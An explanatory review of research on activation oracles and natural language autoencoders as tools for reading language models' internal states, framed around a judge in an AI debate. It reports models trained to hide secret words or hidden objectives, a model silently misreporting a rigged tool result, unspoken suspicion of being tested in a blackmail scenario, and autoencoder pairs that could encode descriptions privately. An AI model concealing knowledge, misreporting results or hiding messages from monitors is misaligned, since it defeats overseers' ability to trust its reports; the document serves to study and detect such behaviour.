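- **The user's gender.** Models learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle again did better than the earlier interpretability methods.

The earlier methods used up to four steps that researchers had tuned by hand for each task, whereas the oracle needed one question. It may be fairer to compare the oracle with a trick that doesn't use the activations, where the model continues a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best trick of this kind on two of the three tasks.

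The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave them only a name and asked the oracle for a fact such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. These scores are low, but the prompt didn't contain the facts, so the oracle must have got something from the activations.

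In another test, an AI agent had to find out what a model had learned from training on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The agent received ten descriptions from the oracle, which had read the difference between the model's activations before and after this training. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with an existing method. A score of 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the advice but had not recognized that anything was wrong with it. For a judge, missing that the advice was flawed would be a serious gap.

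### Reading the state or recovering the text

Because so much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, it may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would. Researchers call this text inversion. Such answers would be of little use to a judge, who already has the text.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether an oracle could tell when a problem given to Qwen 3 32B lacked necessary information. One version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. They found phrases that could appear in the model's reasoning about either version, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations for those words. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the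 missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59 per cent of the cases where nothing was. The test is harsh, since a model that has not detected a gap may not represent it at all.

The oracle's answers were also often vague. Out of 77 answers about the model's reasoning, 49.4 per cent were too general to be much use. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop paper by the same team, adds that oracles confidently invent details when pressed for specifics. When the researchers asked why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, about 10 per cent of answers were correct and specific. Only about 5 per cent remained after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

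They did find some signs that the oracle was reading more than the text. When they pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the text still looked normal. It also did better when given a list of options, choosing the right reason for a change of approach in 66 per cent of 15 multiple-choice questions. A language model that saw only the same few words scored 47 per cent.

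In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) blame part of the problem on LatentQA's questions. Many of the answers are hard to find in the activations, so training on them may teach an oracle to guess. To write better questions, they had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

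They combined this with activations from several layers, more of the model's own writing and a stronger injection. Their benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. They still describe the gain in ability as marginal and the gain in ease of use as substantial. Oracles trained for one narrow task matched ordinary linear probes but never clearly beat them. A probe may therefore be enough for a question that comes up in every debate, such as whether a statement is a lie, while an oracle is more useful for questions nobody prepared for.

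### How much confidence an answer deserves

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) examines whether a user can tell the good answers from the bad. The researchers tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method.

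Asking oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 did not help. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

Asking the same question twenty times and using the share of replies that agree as the confidence worked much better. In one case, where a model was hiding the word "blue", the oracle's stated confidence was 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer. Repeated sampling gave the right answer 75 per cent and the wrong one 10 per cent. These numbers depend on the amount of randomness in the sampling, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

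If the user can list the possible answers in advance, the best method is to have the oracle score every candidate and take the highest. This made all four oracles more accurate:

| Oracle | Correct when writing freely | Correct when choosing from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Guessing would score 5 per cent. When writing freely, the oracles often produced a generic word such as "secret" or "password", sometimes copied from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, scoring the candidates still revealed the hidden word. The scores were also a good guide to accuracy. Among the more confident half of answers, at least nine in ten were correct.

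In a debate, the debaters' competing answers give the judge such a list. But the method always picks one of them, so the oracle will pick either "harmless" or "trap" even if Alice's network contains nothing about the effect of clause 412.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built from Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery of the user, an oracle's answers were right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated cases with flattery from cases without it, with an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues suggest that this bias explains much of the poor performance in earlier tests. It cannot explain all of the poor performance, because the oracle scored only 0.60 in Jakkli and colleagues' flattery test, which already used AUROC.

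For free-form answers, Bauer and colleagues also recommend repeated sampling. They asked for each secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 per cent to 94.3 per cent among the kept answers, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met the threshold. At these rates, a judge who asked 1,000 questions would get about 194 answers, of which about 183 would be right.

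Answers can also agree because an oracle gives the same ones regardless of the question. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369. A judge who relied on agreement alone could accept a wrong answer like this.

Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. For Qwen3.6-27B, Torrielli and colleagues got 6 per cent accuracy with activations from halfway through the network and 41 per cent with activations from three-quarters of the way through. They could find the best layer because they knew the secret words. A judge who read the wrong layer might conclude that there was nothing to find.

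### Concepts an oracle learns not to report

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from the model under suspicion can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each version and another on the original Qwen, which had no secret.

The comparison was clearest when the models hiding a word would give hints about it. The oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word in 94 per cent of these tests, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles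 did worse on models that refused to give hints, and the differences between them were smaller.

A probe could still detect the missing word inside the oracle that failed to name it. The failure arose between the middle and the end of the oracle's network, and removing the changes training had made to layers 18 to 23 did the most to make the word available again. An oracle's failure to name a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent, even if the oracle works well on other concepts.

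Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, in *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…*, found the same kind of blind spot in models with a preference for Italian food or military submarines. They offer a rough explanation, which they call speculative. If a model always has some trait, every training example contains a trace of it, but no correct answer depends on that trace. The oracle therefore learns to ignore it, along with everything else the examples have in common.

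If this is right, the blind spot could hide a standing habit of misleading clients. It would probably not hide what Alice thinks about one clause, because that thought would be absent from most of the training examples. Fornasiere and colleagues consider oracles most reliable for traits that a model picked up at an identifiable step of its training, because researchers can then train the oracle on an earlier version without the trait. But some traits may emerge gradually or during the first stage of training, which leaves no clean earlier version to use. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well an oracle does on exactly the model it was trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva likewise hold that a test of such a tool has to establish both what the activations contain and what the tool has learned to report.

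### How the question changes the answer

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles from Claude Opus 4.6, rewording a question moved evaluation scores by about ten percentage points in either direction. For example, a question could be worded as why the assistant had answered as it did, or as whether it had answered out of ethical concern. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers think their simple training, on a single narrow set of questions, probably made both problems worse.

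Published scores may also overstate the oracles' accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and used a separate set of prompts to choose the better one. A judge facing a new dispute can't choose the wording this way, because there are no known answers to check it against.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a question gives an oracle a cue it can use to make up an answer. The following hypothetical exchange shows how this could mislead a judge. While Alice writes that clause 412 is harmless, the judge asks the oracle, "What does this model associate with clause 412?" The oracle answers, "A deadline for warranty claims." The judge then asks, "Why is the model hiding that clause 412 is a trap?", and it answers, "It wants the supplier to avoid paying for repairs."

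The judge had already assumed in the question that there was a trap and that it was being hidden, so the oracle only had to add a motive to produce the second reply, which sounds like a confession. The reply about the deadline is better evidence, because nothing in the question suggested a deadline. But the deadline is in the contract, so the oracle may have just recovered it from the text.

The judge could ask the oracle the same leading question about activations from a clause that both debaters accept as harmless. If the oracle reports a sinister motive there too, the judge should disregard its answer about clause 412. The judge should also be wary of letting debaters choose the questions, since Bob would benefit from asking why Alice is lying, and Alice would benefit from asking why she is so sure.

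Giving the oracle two options removes some of the cue, but the oracle may then favour the option it read last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. To account for this possible bias, the researchers ask in both orders and average the results.

Suppose the oracle's logit for "trap" is 1.5 higher than its logit for "harmless" when "trap" comes last, but 0.5 lower when "harmless" comes last. On average, "trap" is ahead by 0.5 logits, which gives it a probability of about 62 per cent. The first order alone would have given 82 per cent. Averaging corrects for the order of the options, but it doesn't help when both options are wrong.

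### Whether a model is its own best reader

Karvonen and colleagues built each oracle from the model it would examine. They cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who found that models explain their own computations better than a different model can. This suggests that a copy of Alice would be best at interpreting Alice's activations.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that other evidence of self-knowledge in models is weaker than it looks. Under the paper's definition, a model introspects in the strong sense only if it uses information about its internal state that nobody could get from the input alone (privileged access) and represents facts about its own representations instead of just using them.

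Singh and colleagues re-examined a type of experiment in which a model sees sentences with labels that researchers have calculated from its activations, and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the model or better, so success at this task does not by itself show that a model can inspect its own activations. When Singh and colleagues used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label.

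In some experiments, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it notices an injected "thought". Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "the prompt did this" as an answer, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual.

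This critique applies only indirectly to oracles. Singh and colleagues chose to study models without special training for the task, whereas an oracle has been trained on a million examples. Binder and colleagues had earlier found that a trained model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider did. Singh and colleagues accept that this result is consistent with privileged access, but they object that the model might be simulating what it would do rather than observing itself.

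A judge doesn't need an oracle to introspect in the strong sense. If the oracle reports Alice's activations accurately, the verdict doesn't depend on whether it also represents facts about its own activations. A copy of Alice could have an advantage as an oracle simply because its network encodes information in much the same way as Alice's. The requirement that an oracle provide information beyond the input does matter to a judge, because it rules out oracles that rely on text inversion.

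Using a copy also makes it harder to tell where an answer came from. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle built from Qwen whether Qwen was hiding information about politically sensitive events in China. The oracle sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations. It had learned about the events in the same training as Qwen, and the additional training that made it an oracle had apparently made it less likely to censor them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well.

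In the contract debate, an oracle might recover the wording of clause 412 from Alice's activations, use its own knowledge of law to spot the trap, and report the trap as something Alice knew about. The judge would be right to reject the clause but could wrongly conclude that Alice had lied. An oracle built from a different model could make the same mistake. The researchers could rule out this mistake in the secret-word tests because the original oracles had never learned which word each model was hiding. A judge can't similarly assume that an oracle knows nothing about contracts.

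## Natural language autoencoders: internal states described in sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without needing a question, whereas an activation oracle needs one, and the question can suggest the answer. The autoencoder is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the words must have carried information about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar design. In the contract debate, a judge could read a few sentences about Alice's activations at clause 412 without first bringing up traps or deception.

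### Describing and rebuilding an activation

Both models start as copies of the target, the model that researchers want to examine. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of the target, usually about two-thirds of the way through. They insert it into the first copy's prompt in place of a word, and this copy writes a description z of four or five short passages. The second copy keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z and produces ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. After rescaling every activation to a length of 1, training minimises the average of

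L = ‖h − ĥ‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and rebuilding from descriptions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

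An untrained copy writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the first copy to produce these guesses from the activations, and the second to reconstruct the activations from the guesses. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

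In the second stage of training, which doesn't use Claude's guesses, the describing model writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards the ones that lead to the smallest rebuilding error. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns to use the descriptions better. The FVE rises by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished pairs. The researchers never need to know what an activation contains, whereas an oracle learns from questions with known answers.

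The descriptions also became more informative during training. The researchers tested them on facts they expected the activations to contain, and scores improved for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions. A model that read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they are better for comparing stages of training than for showing that a judge needs the tool.

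### What keeps the descriptions readable

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or in English, so the two models could develop a private code and score just as well. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score based only on rebuilding can detect this. Suppose the describing model swapped the words "harmless" and "trap" everywhere, and the rebuilding model swapped them back before reading. Every rebuilt activation would be the same as before, but a judge who read the words in their ordinary sense would conclude the opposite of the truth about clause 412.

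The descriptions are readable mainly because training starts from readable guesses written by Claude and penalizes the describing model for drifting far from their style. In early runs without this start, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE improved. The describing model could also raise the FVE by copying out the text that produced the activation. The descriptions sometimes quote that text, but they are limited to about 500 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and the training texts were longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a private code would probably emerge with enough training, though they have not seen one.

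The researchers tested for hidden codes by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the rebuilding model. Reordering the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

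Denamganaï replaced the rebuilding model with one from a different pair. For descriptions of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement did as well as the original at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better by 12 percentage points, but this advantage disappeared when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts. The Gemma pair may therefore use some private conventions, but they seem too weak to explain the larger problems with these descriptions.

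### A tool that returned the wrong answer

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one conversation, a user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had been told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately. It answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

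Anyone with the full transcript can see the mismatch, but can't tell whether the model overlooked the tool's output or deliberately concealed it. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and went back to that stored answer when it replied. They also referred to deception and incorrectness, but only at the point where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive the user.

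They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much the features of a sparse autoencoder contribute to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before the tool returned anything. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. The model drew on both when it wrote its answer, but more strongly on the result it had already computed.

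The graph is good evidence for the account of the calculation, but it does not test the conclusion about intent. That conclusion depends on the lack of any mention of deception in the descriptions at earlier points. This is weaker evidence, because each description covers one layer and leaves out part of the activation.

The descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples.

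Researchers can test a description more directly by editing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme, and the descriptions suggested it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description. They then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced the intended change about half the time.

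A second experiment changed a belief instead of a word the model was about to write. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions and edited the activation to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model. These experiments show that some of the descriptions' content affects the model's behaviour, but a judge can't assume that every sentence has this kind of support.

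### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. Some models write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested, and testers can then discount the result. A model may also suspect a test without writing so. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to have it replaced and that he was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him. In one run, its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

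To measure such suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and obtained a description at each one. A grading model then checked whether any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being tested. It had to distinguish direct references to a test from remarks about the format of a question. Its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97 per cent of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

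The researchers applied this measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in ten of them, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for ordinary coding could be anywhere from below 1 to about 14 per cent, so the 5 per cent line is only a rough guide. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives some figures far above that line, with 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and 16 per cent for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The figure for real conversations on claude.ai was below 1 per cent.

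Nobody can observe directly whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief and checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction:

- **Real use or evaluation.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on real conversations.
- **Pushing the activations.** The researchers found the difference between the model's activations when its prompt said that it was undergoing testing and when a matching prompt did not. Adding this difference raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six.
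- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

Each check has a weakness. Pushing the activations changes what the describing model reads, so the result shows that the tool can detect this direction, but not that the model had a belief beforehand. Rewriting a prompt would change the description even if it only summarized the text. Still, all three results would be hard to explain if the descriptions were invented.

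The percentages are not calibrated, so a figure of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, which makes them useful mainly for comparisons. If each description had an independent 1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 10 per cent of transcripts, and sampling 50 would flag about 40 per cent. The actual error rate must have been much lower, given how few ordinary transcripts the measure flagged.

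The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. The replies were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 samples usually missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions taken right next to that passage did not mention a test.

The researchers sampled so few tokens because each description is about 500 tokens long. They consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token in a 150-word argument from Alice would produce roughly 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, so the judge would need another model to search or summarise the descriptions.

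In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the computation needed by averaging up to 256 neighbouring activations and describing the average. Averaging can also help with information spread over a whole passage. In one test, Qwen3-8B could not finish an office task because a tool was broken, so it made up a result. Descriptions of the made-up passage sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases became more common as the average covered more of the passage, until it extended beyond the passage. But averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was much easier to read at one token than anywhere else.

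### Repeating the hidden-objective audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents auditing the version of Claude that Marks's team had trained to exploit the supposed biases of reward models. The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original experiment. An agent succeeded only if it established that the model knew its habits exploited these supposed biases.

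Without access to the training data, agents that could read the descriptions found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. According to Anthropic, agents without the descriptions found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions from across the reply, and saw that they labelled the habit a known bias of reward models. The clearest references to the bias tended to appear at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

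The descriptions could therefore express the idea that connected the model's habits, while the sparse autoencoder in the same audit had no feature for that idea. The researchers had trained both tools only on general text. The descriptions helped agents find the reason for the habits, but not more of the habits themselves.

The descriptions still raised the agents' success rate when they could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the part that contained the invented documents about reward models. In that part, the agents searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did worse with all the data because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly looked there. A simple search can therefore work better than the tool when an auditor has the right documents, but in practice the damaging data may be rare or impossible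 to identify.

The success rate also depended on knowledge that an auditor may lack. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located the idea of reward-model bias there. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they considered the old rules unfair to it. They settled the new rules by hand-grading 22 reports before scoring the rest.

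The describing model had also learned about the invented study, so some of the information may have come from its own memory, as with oracles built from a copy of the target. Denamganaï cites work by Li and colleagues showing that descriptions of activations often reflect the describing model's own knowledge instead of the target's. This matters less in an audit than in a debate, because the copy's memory is evidence of what the original learned.

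### Reliable themes and invented details

The descriptions contain many confabulations, or fluent statements that are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of a text in which Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly reflects that the text reveals the real name behind a stage name, but every name it gives is wrong: Kristopher Ellis, then the surname Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

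The descriptions are more reliable about broad themes than about details. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that, in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations, claims about a text's theme were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent for finer details. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean royal records, for example, one description named a real historical source that the passage did not mention.

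Lek and colleagues tested four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. An unsupported claim may still accurately report something the model inferred, but contradicted names and quotes cannot be explained this way. Even so, another model could use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. A description can therefore be very informative overall even when most of its individual claims are unreliable.

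For Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. But when Lek and colleagues trained new pairs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing errors increased as the pairs got better at rebuilding the internal states. Zhang and Turner found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of claims they judged plausible fell from 21 per cent at the start of the second training stage to 7.6 per cent at the end.

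They also started a pair from false guesses by telling Claude to write nonsense related to each text and training the models on that. The pair had an FVE of 0.68, close to a normal pair's 0.70, but only 0.7 per cent of its claims were plausible. The FVE probably stayed high partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly. A typical description ends with a passage about that word, and a pair trained only on this passage reached 0.67. The researchers used one small model and less training data than Anthropic, but the experiment shows that a pair can score well even when almost none of its claims are plausible.

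Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this follows from the method. Rebuilding an activation from a description tests whether the description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a sentence can do that while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf number leads to one book without describing its contents. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users still rely on the rebuilding score as their main test of faithfulness, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that the training does not require faithfulness.

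Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check single claims by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much the rebuilding model's error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, but the results for individual descriptions were too noisy for this to be more than a weak check. Repetition was more useful, because when they described the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes, give more weight to recurring claims, compare factual claims with the original text, and seek independent evidence before fully trusting a conclusion.

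If the word "trap" appeared in the descriptions of many tokens while Alice defended clause 412, the judge would have a good reason to investigate. The judge should give almost no weight to a single description claiming that the trap would cost the client two million pounds. But these rules are based on claims about the text, which researchers can check. Nobody knows whether claims about a model's own thinking are false as often.

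Changes to training can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accurate claims during a short final phase of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used such a reward from the start, the models avoided mistakes by writing vaguer descriptions.

In Flow-NLA, a method from Lek and colleagues, the rebuilding model receives the activation with random noise added, along with the description, and has to remove the noise. If it instead has to make a single best guess from the description, some useful descriptions earn no extra reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description rules out up and down. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the best guess doesn't improve. But narrowing the answer to left or right does help the model remove the noise. On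 three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

### When a description can beat the transcript

In most of these tests, the truth was already in the text. A judge who has the transcript needs to know when a description of an activation could add anything. Denamganaï answers this with information theory. Let T be the transcript so far, h an activation, Z its description, and Y whether some claim is true. I(Y; Z) measures how much Z reveals about Y. If the transcript settles the claim, then

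I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) and I(Y; Z | T) = 0.

The first part holds because each step, from transcript to activation and from activation to description, can only lose information. The second part means that a judge who fully understands the transcript learns nothing more about Y from the description.

A description can add information only when the transcript leaves the claim open. This can happen because an activation depends on the model's weights as well as on the text, and the judge does not know what the weights have learned. Alice's weights, for example, affect whether her network represents clause 412 as a trap, though not whether the clause contains a deadline. Two models could write the same defence of the clause even if only one of them represents it as a trap. The hidden motive in the audit was similar.

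The formula applies to ideal readers, but a real judge may find a description easier to use than the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With nearly every wording of the questions, the model was more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from the descriptions. A judge who can use a strong assistant may therefore gain little from descriptions of a weaker model's activations.

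Denamganaï also tested how well descriptions separate true from false claims. An AI judge, standing in for a person, had to find a true account of a conversation among up to eight altered versions, each with one or two false claims. Some answers can be guessed without evidence, so each judge also tried the task with evidence from the wrong conversation. If A is the judge's score with the right evidence and F its score with the wrong evidence, the gain is

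(A − F) / (1 − F).

With descriptions of Qwen's activations, A was 0.615 and F was 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. The gain was about 25 per cent for Gemma. With the transcript instead of the descriptions, the gain was 92 to 100 per cent, partly because another model had read the transcripts to remove doubtful alternatives. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from, as one would expect if they convey themes but not details.

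In a second experiment, Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions after a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The transcript did not settle whether the hint had changed the answer, so Denamganaï repeated the question without the hint to find out. A linear probe on the activations could partly distinguish the cases where the answer had changed from those where it had not, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and judges who read them gained at most 8 per cent. The experiment covered only one token per answer, so descriptions of other tokens could have mentioned the hint. Still, it shows that a description can omit information that the activation contains and a judge needs.

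Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied the causes of ordinary mistakes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They gave AI agents many transcripts like this and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents that could also use natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders did no better than agents with only the transcript.

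The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but they misled the agents about as often. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that really did change the behaviour. A judge who saw "trap" and "warranty" in the descriptions of Alice's defence would similarly have to work out whether the trap affected what she chose to write.
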